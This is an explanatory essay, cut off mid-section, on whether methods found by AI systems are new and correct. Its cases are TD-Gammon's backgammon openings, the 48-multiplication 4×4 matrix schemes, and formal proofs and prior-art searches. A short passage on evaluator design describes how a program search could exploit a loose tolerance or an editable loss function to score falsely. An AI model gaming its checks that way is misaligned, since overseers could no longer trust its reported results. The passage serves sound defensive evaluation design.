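# Learning new methods from AI systems, and checking that they are new

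## What it means to learn something new from a machine

For decades, computer programs have produced game strategies, algorithms and proofs that their makers or users call new, and people have tried to learn from them. Backgammon players did so in the early 1990s, chess and Go players did so later, and mathematicians now do so with proofs that language models write. To say that people have learned a new method from a machine is to say that the method works, that nobody had it before, that the machine did more than recall it or combine known pieces, and that people can use it without the machine. In practice, a method can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, it can be new but impossible for a person to learn, or people can learn it well even though it was already known generations ago.

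### TD-Gammon and the opening slot

The backgammon program TD-Gammon is an early case, and people have since checked its advice with much stronger programs. In backgammon, two players roll dice to race fifteen checkers each around a track of 24 points, in opposite directions. A checker alone on a point is exposed, because an opponent who lands there hits it and sends it back to the start.

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon around a neural network that takes in a position and puts out an estimate of how the game will end. The network trained by self-play, which means that it played both sides of every game and had no human games to copy. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, sets out the steps. At each turn the network scores every position it could move to, and the program plays the move with the best score. A learning rule then adjusts the network's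 weights so that each estimate comes closer to the one that follows it:

$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at turn $t$, $w$ are the weights, $\alpha$ is a small constant that sets the step size, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back in the game the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Apart from the rules, that result is the only outside information the bare network gets.

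The first games were random and could last thousands of moves. After a few thousand games the network could hit, play safe and build points, and the best network that saw only the board reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. Tesauro then added hand-made inputs based on human experts' concepts, and every version of TD-Gammon from 1.0 onwards used them. So the versions that changed how people play learned without imitating human games, but they started with some human ideas about what matters on the board.

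The change was in the opening. Three opening rolls, 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1, leave a player with a 1 that has no obvious use. The player can "slot" by moving a checker from the 6-point to the 5-point, where it stands alone, hoping to cover it next turn and so own a very valuable point. If the opponent hits it, the player loses 20 steps in the race. The player can instead "split" the two rearmost checkers by moving one from the 24-point to the 23-point, which gains less and risks less. *In the Beginning* (Robertie, 1983) tallied the choices of 16 leading players over four years of matches and found that they slotted every time with 2-1 and 5-1 and 98% of the time with 4-1, but TD-Gammon scored the split higher.

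Experts could check this with a rollout, in which a computer plays a position to the end several thousand times with different dice rolls and averages the results. The average estimates the position's "equity", which Tesauro and Galperin define as its expected value. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published a TD-Gammon rollout in the magazine *Inside Backgammon* in which the split beat the slot. A few top players tried the split and had some notable tournament successes with it. According to Tesauro, by 1995 nearly every expert played the split, and the slot had almost disappeared from tournaments.

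However, TD-Gammon played both sides in its own rollouts, so its mistakes in any kind of position that it played badly would also distort the results. Tesauro thought this mattered little in practice, since even rollouts by mediocre programs had proved reliable in most normal positions. Woolsey (1995) was more cautious in *Opening Rolls*. When the opponent hits a slot, the game often turns into a "back game", in which the player who has fallen behind holds points deep in the opponent's home board and waits for a late shot. A program that plays back games badly will underrate the slot.

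He was right to worry. Robertie (2006) reports in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* that as later programs improved at back games, the slot gained value with all three rolls and overtook the split with 2-1. Keith (2006) gives figures from one of those programs, GNU Backgammon, in *How to Play the Opening Rolls*. According to *Rollouts of Opening Moves*, the program played each option 46,656 times in its rollouts. That number is 36 × 36 × 36, so every sequence of the first three rolls comes up equally often.

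| Opening roll | Robertie: top players who slotted, 1983 | Woolsey: state of the evidence, 1995 | Keith: online players who split, 1994–2004 | Keith: equity of split minus slot, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | 100% | about equal | 60.1% | −0.0043 |
| 4-1 | 98% | split clearly better | 74.5% | +0.0087 |
| 5-1 | 100% | split a bit better | 72.8% | +0.0087 |

The margins are tiny, less than a hundredth of a point per game. Experts disagree on how to read them. Robertie calls the slot clearly wrong with 4-1 and reasonable with 5-1, but in Keith's figures the gap between the two plays is the same for both rolls. Keith adds that the gap with 4-1 has been shrinking as programs get stronger, and that the slot may one day be the better play there too. The conversion was also not quite as complete as Tesauro made it sound. In Keith's sample of online games, most of them between advanced or expert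 players, the slot still made up 20% of the plays with 4-1, 24% with 5-1 and 36% with 2-1. Still, players largely abandoned a near-unanimous habit on a program's advice, and for two of the three rolls the advice has held up.

### A result, a procedure and a concept

A result is the answer to a single case, such as "With an opening 4-1, split" in backgammon. A procedure, such as an algorithm, a strategy or a proof technique, is a method that someone can apply to many cases. A concept, as used here, explains when the procedure applies and when it does not. A machine can supply any one of these without the others, which caused problems for backgammon players.

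Backgammon players turned a result from the programs into a bad procedure. According to The Gammon Press' *Split or Slot?* (2015), copying the programs' opening plays did no harm in itself. But those three rolls were the best-known examples of slotting, so players concluded that slotting was nearly always a mistake and began to miss strong slots in many kinds of later positions.

Robertie's 2006 article supplies the missing concept. The right play differs among the three rolls because the other checker lands in a different place. The value of the 5-point cannot explain the difference, since all three rolls offer the same slot. With 4-1 the other checker lands on the 9-point, and from there 30 of the 36 possible next rolls make a good blocking point, so there is no need to gamble. With 2-1 it lands on the 11-point, where it helps only a couple of extra rolls, so the risk of the slot is worth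 taking. Robertie's rule is that the more of your upcoming rolls improve your position naturally, the less you should want to take risks. A player who understands this rule can use it in positions that nobody has rolled out.

The program only put out numbers, and people worked out this rule to explain them. Woolsey had already suggested much the same reason for the 4-1 play in 1995. We can't tell from this whether the network itself contained anything like the rule. Researchers later tried to answer that kind of question for the chess program AlphaZero by extracting concepts directly from it.

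A stranger example from Tesauro's article shows how tempting it is to draw a general concept from a result. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon recommended moving the two rear checkers up to the 17-point instead, which looked wrong to trained players. In a TD-Gammon rollout, its choice came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point, a large margin compared with those in the table. From this and similar results, many experts concluded that the 17-point is in general a better defensive foothold than they had realised. They may be right, but players gave up slotting after the same kind of inference, and one position cannot show how widely the lesson applies.

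### New to whom?

For at least a century and a half before the 1970s, the split was the accepted way to play 2-1, according to Robertie's 2006 article. Slotting took over when a generation of players, many of them from chess, made fast blockades fashionable. Robertie noted in his 1983 survey that most earlier authors had called the two plays equally strong. TD-Gammon independently rediscovered a result that people had already found and then dropped.

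"New" here has at least three senses. The split would have been new to a learner who came to the game in 1980 and had never seen a strong player choose it. It was new to TD-Gammon, because nobody had given the system a game or an instruction that contained it. It was not new to the literature, because an earlier human record of it existed. A claim that something is new to the literature is always provisional and depends on how thorough the search was, because a search can miss an earlier record.

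In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea P-creative, for psychological, if it is new to the person who generated it, however many others have had it before. An idea is H-creative, for historical, if it is P-creative and has never occurred before in history. She counts programs that arrived at scientific laws centuries after their discovery as P-creative. Her example in *Creativity in a nutshell* is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden considers the girl imaginative even though Shakespeare had the idea first.

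Boden attaches a condition to that story that has since become more important. If an adult had been talking around the subject with the girl and had slipped in one or more of the key ideas, we might well hesitate to give her the credit. The same applies to a machine, so judging whether an idea is "new to the system" has to take into account what its users told it as well as what it trained on.

Her two categories both concern whoever has the idea, so neither describes the person who learns it afterwards. They also leave out output that is new to the literature but not to the system that produced it, which can happen when a user gives a program an unpublished idea. In her scheme, anything new in history must also be new to its originator.

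It also helps to ask which part of a discovery is claimed to be new. With an opening 5-2, programs found that moving a rear checker from the 24-point to the 22-point is at least as good as the standard play. Keith describes this move as unheard of before the 1990s, and all sixteen experts in a survey from the 1980s played the standard move. But he also quotes three books from the 1970s that condemn the move, one of them as "a really bad play". The move was therefore already in the literature, and the programs added the finding that it is sound. A search only for earlier appearances of the move would have missed that.

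### Why strength does not show new knowledge

A machine can beat every human without knowing anything that people don't. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have.

Early chess engines are a clear example of success through computing power. Programmers wrote human chess knowledge into them, and the engines won by tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. They searched vastly more variations than any person could consider. Someone who studies a move found this way may learn just that it is good, because the only reason for it may lie in too many variations to hold in one's head.

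New reasoning over old knowledge is harder to define, and the backgammon openings are probably an example. Every expert in 1990 knew what a checker on the 9-point was for and what a slot could gain, but they weighed these things differently from the program. Schut and colleagues use "super-human knowledge" both for this case and for wholly unknown ideas, so the phrase in their work does not necessarily mean an idea that no human has had.

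One way to tell a program's knowledge from its calculation is to turn off the search and see how well it still plays. Deep search is already impractical in backgammon, where 21 distinct dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each give several hundred continuations per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that TD-Gammon's positional judgement rivalled that of human experts even without any lookahead. In a written assessment that Tesauro quotes, Woolsey similarly found the program far better than himself in vague positions that call for judgement, but weaker in technical ones where a human could calculate the answer.

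AlphaZero's network and search are harder to separate. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and Monte Carlo tree search uses those suggestions to decide which lines to explore further. A surprising move, like the famous move 37 that the related program AlphaGo played in Go, might come from the network, the search, or the two together.

Experts revised their backgammon openings because of TD-Gammon, even though it had not beaten the best humans. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38, and version 2.1 lost to Robertie by a single point over 40. These samples are small for a dice game, but they do not show superhuman play. Robertie thought version 2.1 would be the favourite in a long session, partly because fatigue and carelessness would not affect its play, but that advantage is no use to people who hope to learn from it.

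### Using a machine and learning from it

People can rely on an AI system's results without learning from it, as biologists do with AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) classes AlphaFold as a tool that performs at a superhuman level but whose discoveries have not yet become new human intuitions. The paper offers this as an observation and did not measure it. A biologist who looks up a structure may do excellent science with it, but she is no better than before at working out the next protein's shape without the program.

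One group of researchers argues that people will permanently adopt a machine's strategy only if it is hard for humans to find, possible for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. To test this, the researchers paid 1,155 people to pick routes of ten moves through networks of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people tend to avoid, to reach the +400 links. The participants formed 30 populations of five generations each, and everyone after the first generation could watch and copy a player from the generation before. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had trained on the task.

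Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one found the best strategy alone, and four others learned it from that player. The strategy spread to humans in all 15 populations that began with machines, and in 9 of them it lasted until the final generation, long after the machines had gone. No network appeared twice, so participants who succeeded had learned a procedure rather than memorised a route. When the researchers asked participants to describe their approach in writing, only about 30% to 50% in each generation mentioned accepting losses. Some of the rest may have followed the strategy without being able to describe it, and others had probably not learned it.

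The task does make learning easy, since the whole strategy fits into a sentence. Nobody has a sentence like that for protein folding.

### Systems that write programs and proofs

Game programs produce moves, but many of the more recent claims concern systems that produce text, which a person can at least try to read.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing, usually with further training to follow instructions and solve problems. That writing may include a paper that contains all or most of a result the model presents. A self-play program such as TD-Gammon, by contrast, trains without human games, so a strategy it finds is probably new to the system.

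Program search puts a language model inside a loop. The model proposes changes to a piece of code, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the loop keeps the better versions as material for the next round. The result is sometimes a procedure in the full sense, an algorithm that works on new inputs, but sometimes the code only builds one particular object and is a single result in the form of a program. The evaluator can score either kind of code without an explanation of why it works, and a person who reads the code afterwards may not be able to find one.

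A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, which is exact enough for a computer to check every step. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, and a human mainly has to verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. The check doesn't show whether someone had already proved the theorem, or whether a mathematician who reads the proof will find a technique to use elsewhere.

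## Checking that a procedure works and beats the known ones

A backgammon rollout only estimates how good a play is, and a stronger program can later overturn the estimate. Methods for multiplying matrices allow a much firmer check, because anyone with suitable software can prove that a proposed method always gives the right answer. Showing that the method beats the known ones is harder, because the comparison depends on the size of the matrices, the kind of entries they contain and which operations are counted.

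### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two square matrices $A$ and $B$, you pair each row of $A$ with each column of $B$, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. For 2×2 matrices, the top left entry of the product is $a_{11}b_{11}+a_{12}b_{21}$, where $a_{12}$ is the entry in row 1 and column 2 of $A$. Each of the product's four entries needs two multiplications, so the ordinary method takes eight. For 4×4 matrices, it takes 64.

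In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough for the 2×2 case:

$$\begin{aligned}
M_1&=(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & M_2&=(a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11}\\
M_3&=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & M_4&=a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
M_5&=(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} & M_6&=(a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
M_7&=(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})
\end{aligned}$$

The four entries of the product are then sums and differences of these:

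$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11}&=M_1+M_4-M_5+M_7 & c_{12}&=M_3+M_5\\
c_{21}&=M_2+M_4 & c_{22}&=M_1-M_2+M_3+M_6
\end{aligned}$$

To verify $c_{11}$, multiply out the four products that it uses:

$$\begin{aligned}
M_1&=a_{11}b_{11}+a_{11}b_{22}+a_{22}b_{11}+a_{22}b_{22}\\
M_4&=a_{22}b_{21}-a_{22}b_{11}\\
-M_5&=-a_{11}b_{22}-a_{12}b_{22}\\
M_7&=a_{12}b_{21}+a_{12}b_{22}-a_{22}b_{21}-a_{22}b_{22}
\end{aligned}$$

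Everything cancels except $a_{11}b_{11}+a_{12}b_{21}$, which is the right answer.

In this expansion, the $a$ always stays to the left of the $b$, so the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix can be divided into four 2×2 blocks, with each block treated as a single entry. Strassen's scheme then takes seven block products. Each is a 2×2 matrix multiplication that takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49.

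The nesting can continue, and each time the matrices double in size, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of seven. Multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices therefore takes $n^{\log_2 7}$, or about $n^{2.807}$, multiplications instead of $n^3$. For $1{,}024\times 1{,}024$ matrices, that is about 282 million instead of 1,074 million.

The scheme uses more additions in exchange for fewer multiplications. The mathematics blog cp4space gives 18 additions for Strassen's original 2×2 version and 15 for a later one, whereas the ordinary method needs four. The extra additions matter less for large matrices, because adding two blocks takes far less computation than multiplying them.

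### An exact check

Strassen's scheme belongs to a family whose members all have the same form. Each of the $r$ products multiplies a weighted sum of entries of $A$ by a weighted sum of entries of $B$, and each output is a weighted sum of the products:

$$m_l=\Big(\sum_{i,j}u^{(l)}_{ij}a_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{j,k}v^{(l)}_{jk}b_{jk}\Big),\qquad c_{ik}=\sum_{l=1}^{r}w^{(l)}_{ik}\,m_l$$

The whole scheme is a list of the fixed weights $u$, $v$ and $w$. It is correct for all matrices exactly when

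$$\sum_{l=1}^{r}u^{(l)}_{ij}\,v^{(l)}_{j'k}\,w^{(l)}_{i'k'}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i=i',\ j=j',\ k=k'\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The sum on the left is the coefficient of $a_{ij}b_{j'k}$ in the output $c_{i'k'}$. For 4×4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. The sum must be 1 in 64 of them and 0 in the rest. If the weights are whole numbers and fractions, a computer can check every equation without rounding. Mathematicians call a list of weights that satisfies all the equations a decomposition of the matrix multiplication tensor, and the smallest possible $r$ the tensor's rank.

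This check is a proof, so nobody has to trust the system that found the weights or understand how it found them. When DeepMind released the 48-multiplication scheme described below, contributors to the Lean community's public chat wrote it out as code and expanded it with SymPy, a program that manipulates symbols instead of numbers. The outputs matched the ordinary product. One contributor also attempted a proof in Lean.

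### Records and their conditions

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a system that searched for decompositions by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. The scheme works in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. An unwanted term such as $2a_{12}b_{21}$ vanishes in that arithmetic, but would make the answer wrong with ordinary numbers. AlphaTensor's scheme satisfies the 4,096 equations only modulo 2, so it did not improve on Strassen's 49 multiplications for ordinary numbers.

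That changed in May 2025, when *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presented a DeepMind program search that had found a scheme with 48 multiplications. Its weights include ½ and the square root of −1, so it suits matrices of complex numbers. It also gives exact answers for real matrices, but its intermediate steps use complex numbers. In June, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gave a version without complex weights that still uses 48 multiplications.

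Novikov and colleagues wrote that a rank below 49 had been an open problem for 56 years over "any field with characteristic 0", which covers the rational, real and complex numbers. A hurried reader could take this to mean that nobody had multiplied two 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications. In fact Shmuel Winograd's method of 1968 does it with 48, as a post on MaplePrimes, a site for users of the mathematics program Maple, pointed out a week after the announcement. Winograd computes each output as

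$$c_{ij}=(a_{i1}+b_{2j})(a_{i2}+b_{1j})+(a_{i3}+b_{4j})(a_{i4}+b_{3j})-p_i-q_j,$$

$$p_i=a_{i1}a_{i2}+a_{i3}a_{i4},\qquad q_j=b_{1j}b_{2j}+b_{3j}b_{4j}.$$

Each of the 16 outputs needs two multiplications of its own, which makes 32. Computing the four values of $p_i$ takes eight more, and so does computing the four values of $q_j$. Each of these values is reused for every output in its row or column, so the total is 48.

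The weakness shows when you expand the first product, which gives $a_{i1}a_{i2}+a_{i1}b_{1j}+b_{2j}a_{i2}+b_{2j}b_{1j}$. The output should contain $a_{i2}b_{2j}$, but the expansion contains $b_{2j}a_{i2}$. For numbers these are equal. For matrices they usually are not:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

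The last term has the same problem, since $b_{2j}b_{1j}$ has to cancel against $b_{1j}b_{2j}$. So Winograd's method fails on blocks and can't be nested the way Strassen's can. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46 multiplications, but it too requires entries that commute, meaning they give the same product in either order. It also requires division by 2, which a later method by Rosowski avoids.

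Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications exist, but say that these are not decompositions of the tensor and do not work recursively. Their claim was correct, but it depended on a condition that was easy to miss. The cp4space post on AlphaTensor made the opposite mistake by listing Winograd's method among those that work over arbitrary rings, which a reader corrected in a comment.

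| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Entries it works for | Works on blocks | Exponent when nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | any | yes | 3 |
| Strassen nested, 1969 | 49 | any | yes | 2.8074 |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | commuting | no | – |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | commuting, with division by 2 | no | – |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | modulo 2 | yes, modulo 2 | 2.7773 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | complex | yes | 2.7925 |
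| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025 | 48 | any with division by 2 | yes | 2.7925 |

"Best known" therefore has at least three correct answers here (46, 47 and 48), and each is wrong under another's conditions.

The exponents in the table come from the same reasoning as Strassen's. If matrices with four times as many rows need 48 times as many multiplications, the count grows as $n^{\log_4 48}$, or about $n^{2.7925}$. For matrices with 1,024 rows, this gives about 255 million multiplications, 10% fewer than Strassen's scheme.

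For smaller matrices, older methods can still use fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve's scheme used alone. For example, 64×64 matrices of ordinary numbers can be multiplied by nesting Strassen's scheme down to 4×4 matrices and using Waksman's method on those. This takes 49 × 49 × 46 = 110,446 multiplications, slightly fewer than the 110,592 that AlphaEvolve's scheme takes when nested three times. But Waksman's method saves multiplications only at the last level, and using it there with AlphaEvolve's scheme lowers that scheme's count to 105,984.

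AlphaEvolve's record was for one size of matrix, and its exponent of 2.7925 was not the lowest that a small scheme had given. According to cp4space, Smirnov had already found a way to multiply a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix with 40 multiplications, which yields an exponent of 2.7743. Purely theoretical methods had reached about 2.371.

### What the evaluator has to catch

AlphaEvolve, the successor to a program search called FunSearch, improved a program that searches for decompositions, and the improved program found the 48 products.

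People supplied the first version of that program, which used a standard numerical method. The method starts from initial weights, measures how far they are from a correct scheme (the "loss") and adjusts them little by little to reduce the loss. Two of Google's Gemini 2.0 language models then proposed edits to the code. The evaluator ran each edited program from several random starting points and scored it on the lowest number of products it reached and how often it reached that number. The edits that Novikov and colleagues print took 15 rounds. They include a different optimiser, added random noise and a penalty that pulls the weights towards whole and half numbers. Overall, the approach beat the lowest known number of products for 14 matrix sizes.

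A numerical search of this kind ends with weights like 0.49998, which could mean exactly 0.5 or could belong to a scheme that is only approximately correct. The evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer, so a scheme could score only if it was exactly correct after rounding.

A small example shows why a tolerance for tiny errors would not have been good enough. Suppose that a scheme has to output both $x_0y_0$ and $x_0y_1+x_1y_0$. An exact scheme of the same form as Strassen's needs three multiplications. With two, $P=x_0y_0$ and $Q=(x_0+\varepsilon x_1)(y_0+\varepsilon y_1)$, you can compute

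$$\frac{Q-P}{\varepsilon}=x_0y_1+x_1y_0+\varepsilon x_1y_1.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, the error is one millionth of $x_1y_1$. An evaluator that accepted errors of that size would wrongly report a saving of one multiplication. If someone tightened the tolerance, the search could shrink $\varepsilon$ and pass again.

Testing on the wrong inputs would be just as bad. Suppose an evaluator multiplies random matrices of whole numbers, compares the results with those of the ordinary method and counts multiplications. Waksman's method, with 46 multiplications, would pass every test and outscore AlphaEvolve's, with 48. Waksman's method could well be in a language model's training data, and the model's users might then announce a method from 1970 as a new record for nested multiplication. This could happen without any intent to deceive on the model's part, because a program search keeps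 whatever scores best.

It also matters which code the model can change. AlphaEvolve lets users mark the blocks of a program that it may edit, and in the matrix work these included the loss function. Some edits added noise to the loss function's target to encourage exploration. This may help the search, but a low loss no longer meant a correct scheme, so the score had to come from separate code that the model could not edit.

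Novikov and colleagues say that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid incorrect suggestions from the language model. But an evaluator catches only the kinds of error it tests for. In the matrix case, people could write an evaluator with no known gaps, because a procedure is correct exactly when it satisfies the 4,096 equations. Few other problems have such a complete test.

### Human set-up and practical value

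Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questioned both the importance of AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method and how much of the work the system had done. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) says he is not an expert on matrix multiplication. He points out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for real matrices the method could require anywhere from 50 to 144 multiplications.

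Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic answered that objection within the month. The objection also never affected the exponent, because a fixed factor of three does not change how fast the count grows. His broader doubt about practical value has held up better.

One reason is the additions. The MaplePrimes post counted 1,264 of them in AlphaEvolve's scheme and 318 in the nested Strassen scheme, before any effort to reduce either number. Researchers have since cut the cost a great deal. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, which works wherever division by 2 is possible. Even so, it takes enormous matrices for the saved multiplication to pay off. Let $T(n)$ be the total number of operations for $n\times n$ matrices. The 48-multiplication version and Strassen's scheme with 15 additions give

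$$T(n)=48\,T(n/4)+204\,(n/4)^2\approx 7.375\,n^{2.7925},$$

$$T(n)=7\,T(n/2)+15\,(n/2)^2\approx 6\,n^{2.8074}.$$

The two are level when the matrices have about a million rows. Below that size, Strassen's scheme uses fewer operations in total.

An operation count also leaves out the time a computer spends moving numbers in and out of memory. According to MaplePrimes, this is why Maple generally doesn't use any of these schemes. The ordinary method reads memory in a convenient order and is usually the fastest.

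Fast schemes can also be less accurate. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, and these schemes add and subtract entries before they multiply, which can magnify the rounding errors. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) presents a variant that loses less precision. University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in an online catalogue of such schemes, lists this variant's leading constant as 9 3/16, compared with 7 3/8 for the variant that needs the least arithmetic, so the more accurate one needs about a quarter more. In November 2026 the catalogue still gave 48 as the lowest known rank.

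Davis was more impressed by another AlphaEvolve result, a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications in the training of Google's language models. It shortened Gemini's training time by 1% and did not depend on the number of multiplications in a 4×4 product.

Davis pointed out that AlphaEvolve has many settings, and that finding good ones may take experience, insight and many attempts. He asked DeepMind to publish how many hours people had spent, how many configurations they had tried and how much computing they had used, for failures as well as successes. The white paper gives part of an answer. For 4×4 matrices the search began from a simple program, while for some other sizes the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into it. Even in the 4×4 case, people chose the numerical method to start from, wrote the scoring rule and told the language models to aim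 for weights close to whole numbers. The 48-multiplication result is no less correct for this, but it is hard to say how much someone else would have to contribute to get a similar result on a new problem.

### The exponent for very large matrices

A later project on the matrix multiplication exponent, $\omega$, reported separately what the people and the machine contributed. This exponent is the smallest power of $n$ that the number of operations can approach as the $n \times n$ matrices grow, using any method. It is at least 2 because the product has $n^2$ entries, and Strassen's scheme shows that it is below 2.81.

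For about forty years, improvements came from the laser method, whose latest form turns the problem into a numerical optimisation. A theorem guarantees that any values that satisfy the constraints give a valid upper bound on $\omega$, so, as with the 4,096 equations, the result can be checked without knowing how it was found.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177, an improvement of about 0.000162. Roughly 60% of that improvement, about 0.000097, came before the researchers used AlphaEvolve. They had rewritten the optimisation to run on parallel hardware, which let them move from about 25,000 adjustable numbers to 7 million. The rest came after they used AlphaEvolve to refine their optimisation algorithm.

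*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the August 2026 record by another 0.000018 in October. On 2 October, OpenAI released a proof, written by an AI system, that $\omega$ is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Researchers had lowered the bound by less than 0.005 in total since 1990.

OpenAI's proof, however, does not contain a procedure. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's machine-generated mathematics, describes the argument as non-constructive. It shows that methods with exponents as close to 9/4 as you like exist, but does not build one. Pass (2026) supplied the missing methods four weeks later in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. He generalises one of OpenAI's steps to reach an identity like Strassen's, which replaces the $v^3$ block products of a $v\times v$ multiplication with far fewer. The construction uses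 a small quantity $\varepsilon$, like the one in the example above, but removes it at the end so that the answer is exact. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are too large for anyone to use it on real matrices.

### What a formal proof settles

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI went further and claimed that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4, which would mean that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) examines what the accompanying Lean proof covers.

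The formal statement defines a method as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one operation, and requires the outputs to equal the matrix product as an exact identity. It then states that the exponent is 9/4 over every field. If Lean accepts the proof, readers can trust that statement without checking 111 pages of argument for mistakes.

The manuscript's theorem is broader than the Lean statement in two ways. It allows methods that divide, and it gives a minimum for each matrix size of at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions. The gap probably doesn't matter for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions does not change it over infinite fields. The minimum for each size still depends on the written argument. It would not show whether 48 is the best possible for 4×4 matrices, because the formula gives only 12 for $n=4$.

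Somebody also has to run the check. OpenAI packaged its statement for Comparator, a tool that checks whether a Lean proof establishes exactly the given statement and uses only Lean's standard axioms. Maier read the statement and found it short and clear, but he did not run the tool. By 30 November he knew of no independent run and no public assessment by a specialist. He also notes that a sign error had led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts in October, none of which had been formalised.

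Other researchers have treated the upper and lower bounds differently. Several have reproved the upper bound. Among them, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, replaced the main tool and extended the result to every field. *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026) uses 9/4 as the current bound. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) relies on a lower bound from the November manuscript for one of its results, but labels it an assumption. This seems the right way to handle the lower bound until specialists have checked it.

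A formal statement can also differ from the intended one by a single word. In Lean's mathematical library, `Ring` describes number systems in which the order of multiplication may matter, and `CommRing` describes those in which it does not. Someone who stated the 4×4 problem with `CommRing` could give a correct formal proof that 46 multiplications are enough, but it would address Waksman's problem instead of Strassen's. A mathematician can catch this by reading the statement if the original question was precise. If it was loosely worded, as with Erdős problem 728, people first have to agree on what counts as an answer.

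## Searching for an earlier discovery

Only a search of earlier work can test whether a correct proof is also new. Finding the same result in an older paper shows that the proof is not new, but a search can miss such a paper if it covers the wrong journals or uses the wrong words.

A thorough search goes roughly like this:

1. State the claim exactly, with all its conditions, and decide whether the result, the proof or the method is supposed to be new.
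2. Search for it under other names, in other fields and in other languages.
3. Look for a more general theorem that implies it.
4. Ask specialists, above all those whose own work comes closest.
5. Record where you searched, when and with what tools, including the searches that found nothing.

The search starts with an exact statement of the claim because a single condition can change the answer, as it did with Winograd's method and AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications. It ends with a record, so that other people can extend the search instead of repeating it. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a research claim in machine-checked mathematics needs a search for earlier work and expert judgement as well as a correct proof.

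### What "open" means for an Erdős problem

The best evidence on how such searches go comes from the many problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers. In early 2024 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects these problems, gives each one a number and a discussion thread, and marks it as open or solved. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, counted 1,105 problems there at the end of October 2025, 685 of them marked open.

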